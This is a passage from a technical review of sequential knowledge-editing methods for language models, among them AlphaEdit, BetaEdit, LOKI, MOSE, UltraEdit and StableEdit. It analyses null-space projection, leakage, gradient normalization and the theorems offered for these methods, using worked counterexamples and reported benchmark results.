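
After 200 edits, O-Edit+ did much better than MEMIT on unrelated prompts but slightly worse on the edits themselves, as expected, because the projection removes part of the correction. By 1,500 edits it did better on every measure, although four in ten of its edits to Mistral-7B had failed. The same projection helped ROME less, raising the share of correct edits from 27% to 41% after 1,500 edits to Mistral-7B. Cai and Cao also tested commonsense reasoning, word prediction and school mathematics. Models edited with MEMIT fell towards zero or chance on these tests after more than 1,000 edits, while O-Edit+ slowed the decline.

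Raising the weight of both penalties from 0 to 1, 10, 20 and 50 increased the share of successful edits on Mistral-7B after 1,500 edits from 19% to 39%, 45%, 47% and 51%. This is better evidence that the constraint helps than a comparison of two editors would be, because only the strength of the constraint changed. However, Cai and Cao raised both weights together, so the gain may come from avoiding the directions of earlier edits, the Wikipedia directions, or both.

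### AlphaEdit projects away from preserved keys

Fang and colleagues project on the input side. AlphaEdit computes its projector once, before the first edit, in four steps.

1. Run about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and collect their keys as the columns of $K_0$.
2. Compute $K_0K_0^\top$. For Llama-3-8B this matrix is 14,336 by 14,336, much smaller than $K_0$ itself.
3. Find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular input directions. The eigenvalue of each is the sum of the squared components of the stored keys along that direction.
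4. Discard the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are above 0.01. Put the remaining ones into the columns of $\hat U$ and set $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$.

The smaller matrix $K_0K_0^\top$ is enough because it has the same null space as the keys. For a direction $u$, the product $u^\top K_0K_0^\top u$ is the squared length of $K_0^\top u$, so it is zero only if no stored key has a component along $u$.

If the eigenvalues of the retained directions were exactly zero, then $PK_0 = 0$. AlphaEdit gives every update the form $\Delta P$, so the edited layer would return

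$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0 .$$

The outputs for all the stored keys would stay the same, whatever $\Delta$ was and however many updates followed. Fang and colleagues therefore dropped the term in MEMIT's objective that penalizes changes to these outputs. In MEMIT's notation, with $K_p$ again for the keys of earlier edits, AlphaEdit minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta PK_p\|^2 .$$

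The terms ask for a good fit to the new facts, a small update, and little change to the outputs of earlier edits. The update that satisfies them best is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1},$$

where $R$ again holds the shortfalls. AlphaEdit thus protects pretrained knowledge with a hard constraint but earlier edits only with a penalty. A new update may disturb an earlier edit if this makes the new fact fit much better. The penalty has an advantage over strict protection, because it still allows an editor to correct the same fact again.

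Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each of three models. For Llama-3-8B on the ZsRE dataset, efficacy was 94.5% with AlphaEdit and 34.6% with MEMIT. After the AlphaEdit edits, the model's accuracy on unrelated questions was 32.6%, close to the unedited model's 31.9%. The difference in efficacy was much smaller for GPT-J, at 99.8% with AlphaEdit and 94.9% with MEMIT.

### Why the null space leaks

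*FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) points out that the guarantee requires an exact null space. But *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that a language model's keys usually give $K_0K_0^\top$ full rank. Every eigenvalue is then positive and the null space contains only the zero vector, so an exact projector would be a matrix of zeros and would block every edit. The cut-off makes editing possible by treating rarely used directions as unused.

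The example with nine stored keys equal to $(1,0)$ and one equal to $(0,1)$ shows what can go wrong. The eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so there is no null space. Suppose that an editor sets the cut-off between them and treats the rare direction as free. To make the edited key $(1,1)$ return $(3,1)$ instead of $(1,1)$, the smallest update of the permitted form is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

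The nine common keys keep their outputs, but the output for the rare key moves by 2. The sum of squared disturbances is 4, compared with 3.6 when ROME makes the same edit exactly. ROME minimizes this sum over all updates that make the edit exactly, so no projection that does so can give a lower sum. The projected update is also longer than ROME's because it makes the whole correction through one component of the key. AlphaEdit's cut-off is far lower than the one in this example, but the mechanism is the same.

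Liu and colleagues define *knowledge leakage* as the length of the change in the stored keys' outputs:

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F ,$$

where $V_0 = WK_0$ and $\Delta$ is the sum of all updates so far. They measured it during 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. With AlphaEdit, leakage was above zero and grew with the number of edits, and it was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no projector but does have a penalty for disturbing these keys.

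The definition also shows why the leakage can grow. If $c$ is the cut-off, each retained direction has an eigenvalue of at most $c$, so

$$\|\Delta PK_0\|_F \le \sqrt{c}\,\|\Delta P\|_F .$$

With a cut-off of 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues cite, leakage is at most 0.14 times the length of the total weight change. Although this factor is small, the bound can keep growing because the projector restricts the direction of the weight change but not its size.

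The measurement may still understate the damage, because Liu and colleagues multiply the weight change only by the sampled keys, and the model also stores facts whose keys are not in the sample. A direction that looks almost unused in 100,000 Wikipedia facts may be important for code or another language, and the leakage score would not reflect a change there.

Sugawara and Okada found that combining edits can also remove the protection. They considered several institutions that each edit a copy of one model with AlphaEdit and then combine their updates. An existing method for combining edits multiplies each update $DP$ from the right by a weight matrix $M$, so the combined update contains terms of the form $DPM$. Even if $PK_0 = 0$, $PMK_0$ is generally not zero, because $M$ can move a protected key into the directions that $P$ retains.

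Splitting 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties and merging them this way reduced edit success from 97.1% to 79.7%, and the score on neighbouring facts from 64.4% to 60.2%, compared with making all the edits in one place. About 14% of the merged update, by length, lay outside the permitted space. Plain averaging preserves the protection because it only multiplies each update by a number.

### BetaEdit's repair and its tests

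Liu and colleagues' own editor, BetaEdit, keeps the projector but adds back the penalty for disturbing the original keys. It also keeps a penalty for disturbing earlier edits, and it includes the keys of earlier edits when it computes the projector. The protected keys before step $t$ enter through

$$C^{(t)} = \lambda_1K_0K_0^\top + \sum_{i<t}K_iK_i^\top ,$$

and the update is

$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^\top P_t\big(\lambda_2 I + (K_tK_t^\top + C^{(t)})P_t\big)^{-1}.$$

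The projector $P_t$ keeps the eigenvectors of $C^{(t)}$ whose eigenvalues are below the cut-off. BetaEdit recomputes it every 1,000 edits because doing so at every step would be slow. Between recomputations, only the penalty protects the newest edits.

They tested 300, 5,000 and 10,000 edits with one edit per update, which is harder than the batches of 100 used in some other papers. For a fair comparison, they gave MEMIT and similar editors a penalty for disturbing earlier edits. The table shows the share of edited prompts where the model's top prediction was the new answer, first after 5,000 edits and then after 10,000.

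| Model and dataset | MEMIT with penalty for earlier edits | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 87.1%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 89.0%, 73.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 97.0%, 93.2% | 84.2%, 0% | 97.4%, 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 85.3%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 90.3%, 78.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, ZsRE | 95.5%, 90.0% | 89.1%, 0% | 96.7%, 92.1% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 74.5%, 27.2% | 95.9%, 82.6% | 96.6%, 86.0% |
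| GPT-J, ZsRE | 95.0%, 0% | 96.5%, 88.3% | 98.9%, 92.5% |

Of the three, only BetaEdit never collapsed. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B, MEMIT lasted longer without a projector than AlphaEdit did with one, while on GPT-J the projector helped a great deal. Projecting onto an approximate null space therefore does not reliably improve on a penalty. The number of edits per update also matters. RLEdit withstood 20,000 edits in batches of 100 in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but gave no correct answers after 5,000 single edits in these tests.

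BetaEdit degraded the models despite its high efficacy. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, accuracy on unrelated facts was 10.2%, compared with 21.8% for the unedited model. The edited model had not collapsed, since it scored 57.4% on MMLU.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of BetaEdit. On Llama-3-8B with 5,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy fell from 89.0% to zero without the leakage penalty, and also fell to zero if the projector ignored earlier edits. On GPT-J, efficacy stayed above 95% after either removal. The weight of the leakage penalty, $\lambda_1$, also needed tuning. The Llama model collapsed at values of 0 and 10, and edits became less effective at 10,000.

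Liu and colleagues also improved MEMIT and two related editors by adding a regularly refreshed projector that protects the keys of earlier edits. With it, all three still worked after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. This result fairly directly supports input-side orthogonality as a way to make edits last. Liu and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the updates overlap, penalizing changes to earlier edits makes the total weight change smaller.

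The method depends on different edits having different keys. BetaEdit normally takes the key at the last token of the subject's name, and CounterFact and ZsRE mostly give each edit its own subject. Liu and colleagues also tried taking the key at the last token of the whole prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". On Llama-3-8B, this reduced efficacy after 300 edits from 96.8% to 54.7%, and efficacy after 2,000 edits from 95.6% to zero. They expect similar trouble when several edits concern one subject or when long prompts mention several subjects.

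### LOKI uses the null space of the weights

AlphaEdit has to collect keys from text before it can edit a model. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) report in *LOKI* that this took about 56 hours for Llama-3-8B on one A100 processor. Their editor computes a null space from the weight matrix, so it doesn't need these keys or those of earlier edits.

Because $W$ in Llama-3-8B has 10,240 more input dimensions than output dimensions, it must map at least that many perpendicular input directions to zero. LOKI finds these directions with an SVD and requires each update to satisfy $W\Delta^\top = 0$, so the update acts only on components of the input that $W$ maps to zero. It learns the new fact by gradient descent, projecting each gradient into the space spanned by these directions and capping the length of the update.

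Eskandar and colleagues justify this by how training builds the weights. Each gradient step adds a matrix whose rows are multiples of the training keys, so the trained rows should contain traces of those keys. Their theorem states that $W$ maps to zero any direction orthogonal to all the training keys. To apply it to the finished model, they assume that the model's keys are almost the same as they were during training, which they call a strong assumption.

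But even with that assumption, the theorem does not establish that old outputs are safe. Protection requires the converse, that the old keys have no component in any direction that $W$ maps to zero. Suppose that $W$ has the single row $(1,0)$, so that the key $(1,1)$ returns 1. The direction $(0,1)$ is in the null space of $W$, so LOKI would allow the update $(0,1)$. After this update the same key returns 2. Moreover, if the keys' covariance has full rank, as Liu and colleagues report, the keys' null space contains only the zero vector, so the theorem is true but applies to no nonzero direction.

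The case for LOKI is therefore empirical. Eskandar and colleagues measured the distance between the weights' null space and AlphaEdit's approximate null space in five layers of Llama-3-8B. The distance ranged from 2.40 to 3.19, compared with 3.69 to 5.01 for random spaces of the same size, so the two spaces are closer than expected by chance but far from identical.

LOKI also selects different layers for each fact. It gives priority to layers whose activations depend strongly on the model's output and weakly on its input, which in practice are mostly late layers. AlphaEdit and MEMIT instead edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. Eskandar and colleagues tested LOKI with one component removed at a time, using 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and the last column measures how well behaviour on unrelated prompts was preserved.

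| Version of LOKI | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Without the null-space projection | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| With AlphaEdit's fixed layers | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The projection mainly protects unrelated knowledge, and the choice of layers mainly helps the edits carry over to paraphrases. LOKI averaged 0.89 over the three measures on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.76 for AlphaEdit. Eskandar and colleagues report a gain of "up to 14%", which is the relative increase on Mistral-7B from 0.76 for the next-best editors to 0.87 for LOKI. LOKI also did well on 600 corrections of longer false passages, where AlphaEdit broke down on Llama-3-8B. On a test of recent facts with GPT-J, LOKI came second to WISE, an editor that stores new facts in additional weights.

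These tests stop at 1,000 edits, far short of the 5,000 at which AlphaEdit collapsed in Liu and colleagues' experiments. By then, the score on unrelated prompts had already fallen from 0.99 after one edit to 0.88 on Llama-3-8B, and from 0.98 to 0.82 on Mistral-7B.

### Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix

MOSE, the editor in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, replaces $W$ with $QW$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning $Q^\top Q = I$. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. This constraint does not require edits to be orthogonal to one another.

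Multiplication by $Q$ preserves the Frobenius norm of the weights, because

$$\|QW\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W^\top Q^\top QW) = \operatorname{tr}(W^\top W) = \|W\|_F^2 .$$

MOSE also preserves the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value, which measures how unevenly the matrix stretches its inputs. Both quantities grew sharply during sequential editing with ROME and MEMIT. If this growth contributes to collapse, MOSE removes that cause for any number of edits.

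Keeping the norm and condition number of the weights constant does not guarantee that the model keeps its knowledge. Multiplying the weights by the orthogonal matrix $Q = -I$ leaves both unchanged but flips the sign of every output of the layer. The weight change then has twice the norm of the original matrix, so a constant norm does not even imply a small total change. In the paper's preliminary experiment, repeatedly multiplying the weights by random orthogonal matrices kept both measures constant, although the same operation would scramble the layer's outputs.

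MOSE therefore relies on a penalty to protect old outputs. It chooses the $Q$ that minimizes

$$\lambda\|QWK_0 - WK_0\|_F^2 + \|QWK_1 - V_1\|_F^2 ,$$

which is MEMIT's trade-off with a rotation in place of an added matrix. An SVD gives the best $Q$ directly. Exact preservation would again leave no room for editing: if the preserved outputs span all output directions, the only $Q$ that keeps them all fixed is the identity.

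The rotation also limits what an edit can write, since it cannot change the length of an output. In the earlier example, the edited key returned $(1,1)$ and the editor wanted $(3,1)$. The closest output a rotation can reach is about $(1.34,\,0.45)$. This may be enough if the model's answer depends mainly on the direction of the output.

In the paper's tests, after 4,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, MOSE scored 98.9% on edited prompts and 89.7% on unrelated ones. AlphaEdit scored 90.2% and 78.3%, and MEMIT scored zero on both. The rotation may not explain all of MOSE's advantage, because MOSE also selects the most responsive layer for each fact and edits that layer and its two neighbours. In the paper's ablation, it performed worse when restricted to one fixed layer.

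## Why normalized updates become nearly orthogonal on their own

UltraEdit and RLEdit compute their updates without projecting them. UltraEdit computes each update from only the current batch of edits and a few running statistics, and its objective contains no keys from earlier edits or from pretraining. AlphaEdit and BetaEdit include such keys because updates computed without them are expected to overwrite old knowledge. Yet in *UltraEdit*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made two million successive edits with their editor, and the models did not collapse. Ma and colleagues attribute this to lifelong normalization, which UltraEdit and RLEdit both use. They argue that it removes a direction that all the updates would otherwise share.

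### One update, step by step

Here $h$ is a key, $g$ is a value gradient, and $k$ numbers a step. For one weight matrix $W$ and a batch of $n$ edits, UltraEdit computes step $t$ as follows.

1. It runs the model on each question together with the new answer and records the key $h_i$ that enters $W$ at the answer's position. A backward pass gives the value gradient $g_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Wh_i$. The loss falls as the new answer becomes more probable, so the output should move along $-g_i$.

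2. It joins the two vectors into $z_i = (h_i, g_i)$ and updates a running mean $m$ and a running sum of squared deviations $S$, entry by entry. If $\bar z_t$ is the mean of the batch and $N_t$ is the number of edits so far, including this batch, then

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n}{N_t}(\bar z_t - m_{t-1}),$$

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + n\,\mathrm{Var}(z_t) + \frac{N_{t-1}\,n}{N_t}(\bar z_t - m_{t-1})^2, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{S_t}{N_t-1}.$$

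3. It centres and rescales each vector, $\tilde z_i = (z_i - m_t)/\sigma_t$, and splits the result into a normalized key $\tilde h_i$ and a normalized gradient $\tilde g_i$.

4. It sets $-\gamma\|\tilde h_i\|^2\,\tilde g_i$ as the desired change in the output for $h_i$, where $\gamma$ is a small step size. With the raw keys as the columns of $H_t$ and the desired changes as the columns of $V_t$, it solves a ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty on the size of the solution:

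$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta H_t - V_t\|_F^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|_F^2, \qquad \Delta_t = V_tH_t^\top(H_tH_t^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

5. It adds $\Delta_t$ to $W$.

The formulas in step 2 give the mean and variance of all the vectors seen so far without storing any of them. The solution in step 4 has the same form as MEMIT's, except that $\lambda I$ replaces the matrix $K_0K_0^\top$ of old keys. The penalty therefore discourages large updates equally in every direction, whether or not old knowledge uses that direction. UltraEdit also computes a single gradient, whereas MEMIT searches for a new value by gradient descent. It doesn't require the subject of the fact to be specified. Ma and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit.

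Written as a sum over the edits in the batch, the update is

$$\Delta_t = -\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde g_i\,\phi_i, \qquad \phi_i = \|\tilde h_i\|^2\,h_i^\top(H_tH_t^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Each term is a column times a row, with the normalized gradient as its output direction and $\phi_i$ as its input direction. The normalized key affects only the length of $\phi_i$. Lifelong normalization therefore changes the output directions of an update but not its input directions, which the raw keys determine.

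This is a problem for Gu and colleagues' explanation. They argue that normalizing the keys turns MEMIT's matrix of old keys into roughly the identity, so $\lambda I$ gives the same protection. But their regression uses the raw keys. Even the normalized keys would not generally have the identity as their covariance, because rescaling each entry separately does not remove the correlations between entries.

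An experiment also counts against this explanation. Ma and colleagues built a refined version of UltraEdit called StableEdit, then removed the factor $\|\tilde h_i\|^2$ from it, so the normalized keys no longer appeared in the update. Over 36 scores on three models and four datasets, the average change was 0.47 percentage points. The benefit must therefore come mainly from normalizing the value gradients.

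### RLEdit adds a trained network

Before solving the regression, RLEdit passes the normalized vectors through a hypernetwork, a small neural network whose output determines the weights of another network. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* that earlier hypernetworks learned to edit one fixed model. After about 100 edits, the model had changed so much that these hypernetworks no longer worked.

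Li and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits. At each step, the hypernetwork receives the gradient for a new fact, computed on the model as edited so far, and returns an update. The reward is higher if the model gives the new answer to a paraphrased prompt, if its predictions on unrelated prompts stay close to the original model's, and if the update is small. The reward also includes the same measures for the last few edits, with less weight on older ones. They adjust the hypernetwork only after a complete sequence, to increase the total reward.

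RLEdit is thus trained directly to avoid disturbing recent edits, so it is a less clean test of normalization than UltraEdit. Normalization alone is also not enough. MEND and MALMEN, two earlier hypernetwork editors, normalize gradients in the same way but scored near zero in most of the long sequences that Ma and colleagues ran.

### The direction that raw gradients share

The value gradients of unrelated edits can share a large component. Their mean is the direction that would reduce the loss for the average edit, and it could reflect anything the edits have in common, such as the form of the answers. If an editor used raw gradients, every update would push the output along this mean as well as in the direction its own edits require.

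Suppose that value gradients have two entries and that four equally common kinds of edit produce the gradients $(50,1)$, $(50,-1)$, $(30,1)$ and $(30,-1)$. Their mean is $(40,0)$, and the standard deviations of the entries are 10 and 1. The cosine between any two of these gradients is above 0.997.

Subtracting the mean leaves $(10,1)$, $(10,-1)$, $(-10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. For two edits drawn at random, the cosine is now 1, 0.98, −0.98 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages zero, but its magnitude is always close to 1. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the four gradients into $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The possible cosines become 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the average is still zero and half of the pairs are now orthogonal.

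To turn two of these gradients into updates, let both edits have the key $(1,1)$, set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, and leave out the factor $\|\tilde h\|^2$. With one edit per batch, the gradients $(50,1)$ and $(50,-1)$ give

$$\Delta_a = -\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_b = -\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two normalized updates have a Frobenius inner product of zero. Without normalization, the first row of each matrix would be 50 times larger, and the cosine between the updates would be 0.999. But $\Delta_b$ still changes the output for the first edit's key because the two edits have identical keys, as in the earlier counterexample.

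The shared direction disappears completely only if the running mean is exact. If it is $(38,0)$ instead of $(40,0)$, every normalized gradient contains an extra $(0.2,0)$, and the average inner product between two of them is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Halving the error reduces this to 0.01, so the remaining overlap shrinks with the square of the error, provided both steps have the same error.

Ma and colleagues give another reason for rescaling. Raw gradients are large in a few directions and very small in others, so an editor that uses them barely changes the output along the small directions and may fail to learn the new fact. Rescaling enlarges the small components and shrinks the large ones.

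### Estimating a mean that moves

The mean of the value gradients changes during editing, because every update changes the model that produces them. Let $\mu_t$ be the true mean at step $t$, taken over all edits that might be requested, and let $m_t$ now stand for the gradient part of the running mean. The error $e_t = m_t - \mu_t$ then follows the recursion

$$e_t = \frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t}\big(e_{t-1} + \mu_{t-1} - \mu_t\big) + \frac{n}{N_t}\big(\bar g_t - \mu_t\big).$$

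Each step shrinks the old error slightly, adds the movement of the true mean, and adds the sampling error of the new batch with a weight that falls as edits accumulate.

If the true mean stayed constant, the error would shrink as more gradients came in. But the running mean gives old gradients the same weight as new ones, so it falls behind when the true mean moves. If the true mean moved by a distance $D$ in the same direction at every step, the running mean would be about $tD/2$ behind after $t$ steps. Ma and colleagues call this a tracking lag. To rule it out, they assume that the true mean's movement at step $t$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^{1+\epsilon/2}$ for some positive $\epsilon$.

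Under this assumption, they prove that the expected squared error, $\mathrm{MSE}_t = \mathbb{E}\|m_t-\mu_t\|^2$, tends to zero. If $\epsilon$ is at least 1, their bound falls in proportion to $\ln t/t$. They derive the running mean from Bayesian statistics by modelling the gradients as draws from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean and covariance. After each batch, the updated beliefs about both become the starting point for the next. Keeping only the variances of the individual gradient entries gives UltraEdit's formulas, apart from small corrections.

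The result for the covariance is much weaker. The bound on its error tends to a constant of at least $d\sigma_+/n$ rather than to zero, where $d$ is the length of a value gradient and $\sigma_+$ is an upper limit on the covariance's largest eigenvalue. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 100$ edits per batch, this is 41 times $\sigma_+$. Guessing that the covariance is zero would give an error of at most $\sigma_+$, so the bound guarantees nothing useful at this batch size. The actual estimate is probably much better, because the proof adds up the sampling errors of successive batches, many of which would cancel. The argument for near-orthogonality depends on the accuracy of the mean, not the covariance.

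Gu and colleagues tested whether the normalization statistics need to be updated throughout editing. They made 20,000 ZsRE edits with UltraEdit and averaged the results over three models. Efficacy was 84.5% with running statistics, 36.2% without any normalization, and only 1.1% when they stopped updating the statistics during editing. Outdated statistics can evidently be worse than no normalization, which fits the emphasis on tracking. However, the test froze the mean and the scale together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the damage.

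### Theorem 3.8 and its proof

The theorem concerns a version of the update that uses full whitening, $\tilde g_i = \hat\Sigma_t^{-1/2}(g_i - m_t)$, where $\hat\Sigma_t$ is the running estimate of the gradients' whole covariance matrix. Ma and colleagues split each gradient into the true mean and the part specific to the edit, $g_i = \mu_t + \zeta_i$, where $\zeta_i$ averages zero over all possible edits. The update then splits into two matrices, $\Delta_t = \Delta_t^{\text{bias}} + \Delta_t^{\text{spec}}$:

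$$\Delta_t^{\text{bias}} = -\gamma\,\hat\Sigma_t^{-1/2}(\mu_t - m_t)\sum_i\phi_i, \qquad \Delta_t^{\text{spec}} = -\gamma\sum_i\hat\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\zeta_i\,\phi_i .$$

The bias part is what remains of the shared direction because the running mean is not exact.

The theorem assumes that the gradients change smoothly with the weights and have a bounded mean square, that all eigenvalues of their true covariance lie between two positive constants, and that the mean and covariance change less and less. It also assumes that $\phi_i$ and $\hat\Sigma_t^{-1}$ have finite fourth moments, meaning that extreme values are rare enough to keep the average fourth power of each quantity's size finite. Its conclusion has three parts.

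(a) There is a constant $C_{\text{bias}}$, independent of $t$, such that $\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_t^{\text{bias}}\|_F^2 \le C_{\text{bias}}\cdot\mathrm{MSE}_t$.

(b) There is a finite constant $U_{\text{spec}}$ such that $\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_t^{\text{spec}}\|_F^2 \le U_{\text{spec}}$.

(c) For two different steps $t$ and $k$, the expected inner product of the updates equals, as in the earlier formula, $\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde s_t^\top\tilde s_k\,G_{t,k}]$ plus a remainder that vanishes as both $t$ and $k$ go to infinity. Here $G_{t,k} = \sum_{i,j}\langle\phi_t^i,\phi_k^j\rangle$, and $\tilde s_t$ is the expected value of the whitened specific part, $\hat\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\zeta_i$, given the history of keys.

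The vector $\tilde s_t$ represents the information the keys carry about the direction of the correction. For example, if keys for questions about birthplaces tend to occur with similar gradients, two batches of such questions will have similar vectors $\tilde s_t$ and $\tilde s_k$, and their updates will overlap even at late steps. If the keys carry no information about the gradients beyond their overall mean, $\tilde s_t$ is zero and so is the leading term.

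In the proof of (a), the bias part is a column times a row, so its length is the product of their lengths. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the averages of the squares of its factors, separates the two lengths. The assumption on fourth moments bounds the row. The column contains the error $\mu_t - m_t$, and because the gradients are modelled as Gaussian, the higher moments of this error are at most fixed multiples of powers of $\mathrm{MSE}_t$. The proof of (b) is the same with $\zeta_i$ in place of the error, but $\zeta_i$ does not shrink over time, so the result is a constant instead of tending to zero.

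For (c), Ma and colleagues multiply out the inner product of the two updates:

$$\langle\Delta_t,\Delta_k\rangle = \langle\Delta_t^{\text{spec}},\Delta_k^{\text{spec}}\rangle + \langle\Delta_t^{\text{spec}},\Delta_k^{\text{bias}}\rangle + \langle\Delta_t^{\text{bias}},\Delta_k^{\text{spec}}\rangle + \langle\Delta_t^{\text{bias}},\Delta_k^{\text{bias}}\rangle .$$

The last three terms each contain a bias part. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average size of $\langle\Delta_t^{\text{spec}},\Delta_k^{\text{bias}}\rangle$ is at most $\sqrt{U_{\text{spec}}\,C_{\text{bias}}\,\mathrm{MSE}_k}$, which vanishes when $k$ is large. Similarly, $\langle\Delta_t^{\text{bias}},\Delta_k^{\text{spec}}\rangle$ vanishes when $t$ is large, so both $t$ and $k$ must be large.

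To deal with the remaining term, they write each whitened specific part as $\tilde s_t$ plus noise with mean zero given the keys. They treat the noise at different steps as independent, so every product that contains noise averages to zero, leaving only the product of $\tilde s_t$ and $\tilde s_k$. Their formula uses a single vector $\tilde s_t$ for the whole batch. If the keys predicted a different direction for each edit, the leading term would instead be a sum, over all pairs of edits, of each pair's output overlap times its input overlap.

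The theorem doesn't include a rate for the remainder, but the bounds in the proof imply one. If $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ falls in proportion to $\ln t/t$, the bound on the remainder falls in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$, where $t$ is the earlier of the two steps. Quadrupling $t$ then does not quite halve the bound. The constants are unknown, so we can't tell from the theorem how many edits it takes for the overlap to become negligible.

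With raw gradients, the expected inner product also contains $\mu_t^\top\mu_k$ multiplied by the overlap of the input directions. Nothing makes this term shrink, and it is large whenever the mean stays roughly constant and the keys of different batches are similar, even if the edits involve unrelated facts.

Ma and colleagues extend the theorem to RLEdit by assuming that its hypernetwork is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it magnifies the difference between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor. A small error in the running mean then changes the network's output only slightly, so the bias part still vanishes. The specific part also remains bounded.

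Near-orthogonality does not follow, however. A function that adds the same vector to every gradient is Lipschitz continuous, but it would put a shared direction back into every update after normalization had removed it. Layers with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can have the same effect because inputs that average zero then produce outputs with a positive average. If unrelated RLEdit updates are nearly orthogonal, this must be partly because of what the trained network does, which the extension does not establish.

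### The self-reinforcing loop

Accurate statistics make the updates well scaled, according to parts (a) and (b). Ma and colleagues add that well-scaled updates keep the statistics accurate. They prove that the mean gradient moves between two steps by at most

$$\|\mu_t-\mu_{t-1}\| \le L\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_{t-1}\|_F^2},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradients change with the weights, and they give a similar bound for the covariance. Small updates therefore leave the gradient distribution almost where it was, so the statistics from earlier steps remain valid for the next one. Meanwhile, each batch adds more data. In this account, every update improves the conditions for the one after it. The loop makes the assumption of shrinking movement plausible but doesn't prove it, because updates of constant size would allow the mean to keep moving at a constant rate.

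If this loop operates, early edits should make later ones easier, although one would normally expect them to make later ones harder because each edit uses some of the weights' capacity. Ma and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with 20,000 edits made in 200 steps. They measured performance on the edits from the last 100 steps, both in a model that had gone through the whole sequence and in an unedited model given only those steps. The edits worked better in the model that had gone through the whole sequence.

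To explain this, they treat the earlier edits as "virtual samples" for the estimate of the mean. If the true mean does not move, their bound on the squared error after $t$ steps from a fresh start is

$$\frac{d\sigma_+(1+\ln t)}{tn},$$

and $r$ earlier steps simply replace $t$ with $r+t$. With 100 earlier steps, the bound is 18 times lower at the first of the later steps, but only 1.8 times lower at the hundredth. The head start should therefore matter most for the first few batches after the halfway point.

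But the earlier edits also changed the weights, and may have taught the model something useful for the whole sequence, such as the form answers should take. Comparing the two runs can't separate this effect from the benefit of better statistics.

### StableEdit: a warm-up and full whitening

One of the two things StableEdit adds to UltraEdit is a *warm-up*, a separate set of edits that builds up the running statistics before the requested edits begin. Ma and colleagues use 2,000 warm-up edits for sequences of about 20,000 edits, and 20,000 warm-up edits for much longer sequences. StableEdit applies the warm-up edits to the weights, just as it does the requested ones.

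It also replaces entry-by-entry rescaling with full whitening, as in the theorem. The difference matters when the entries of the gradients are correlated. If we rotate the centred gradients of the earlier example by 45 degrees, two of them become $(9,11)$ and $(11,9)$, up to a common factor. Both entries now have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it changes only the gradients' lengths, and the cosine stays at 0.98. Full whitening shrinks the gradients along the diagonal direction in which they vary most, which again brings the cosine to zero.

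Full whitening requires computing the eigenvectors of a $d\times d$ matrix at every step, which raises the time per edit on Llama-3-8B from 0.07 to 0.10 seconds. It also requires much more data than estimating each variance separately. The formula for the estimated covariance applies only after more than $d+1$ gradients, or 4,097 for a layer with 4,096 outputs. If each edit supplies one gradient, a warm-up of 2,000 edits provides less than half that number. StableEdit therefore sets a lower limit on the eigenvalues to keep whitening from greatly magnifying directions that the data barely cover.

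The table shows the effect of removing each addition, measured on Mistral-7B with WikiBigEdit.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableEdit | 78.9% | 72.6% | 47.4% |
| Without the warm-up | 77.0% | 71.1% | 46.8% |
| Without full whitening | 75.1% | 69.6% | 45.5% |
| UltraEdit | 76.0% | 70.2% | 46.1% |

The warm-up and full whitening both help a little, and full whitening helps more. The version with only the warm-up did slightly worse than UltraEdit, which has neither, so the warm-up seems to contribute little by itself. Differences in other settings, such as the ridge penalty, may also have affected this comparison.

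### What the warm-up contributes

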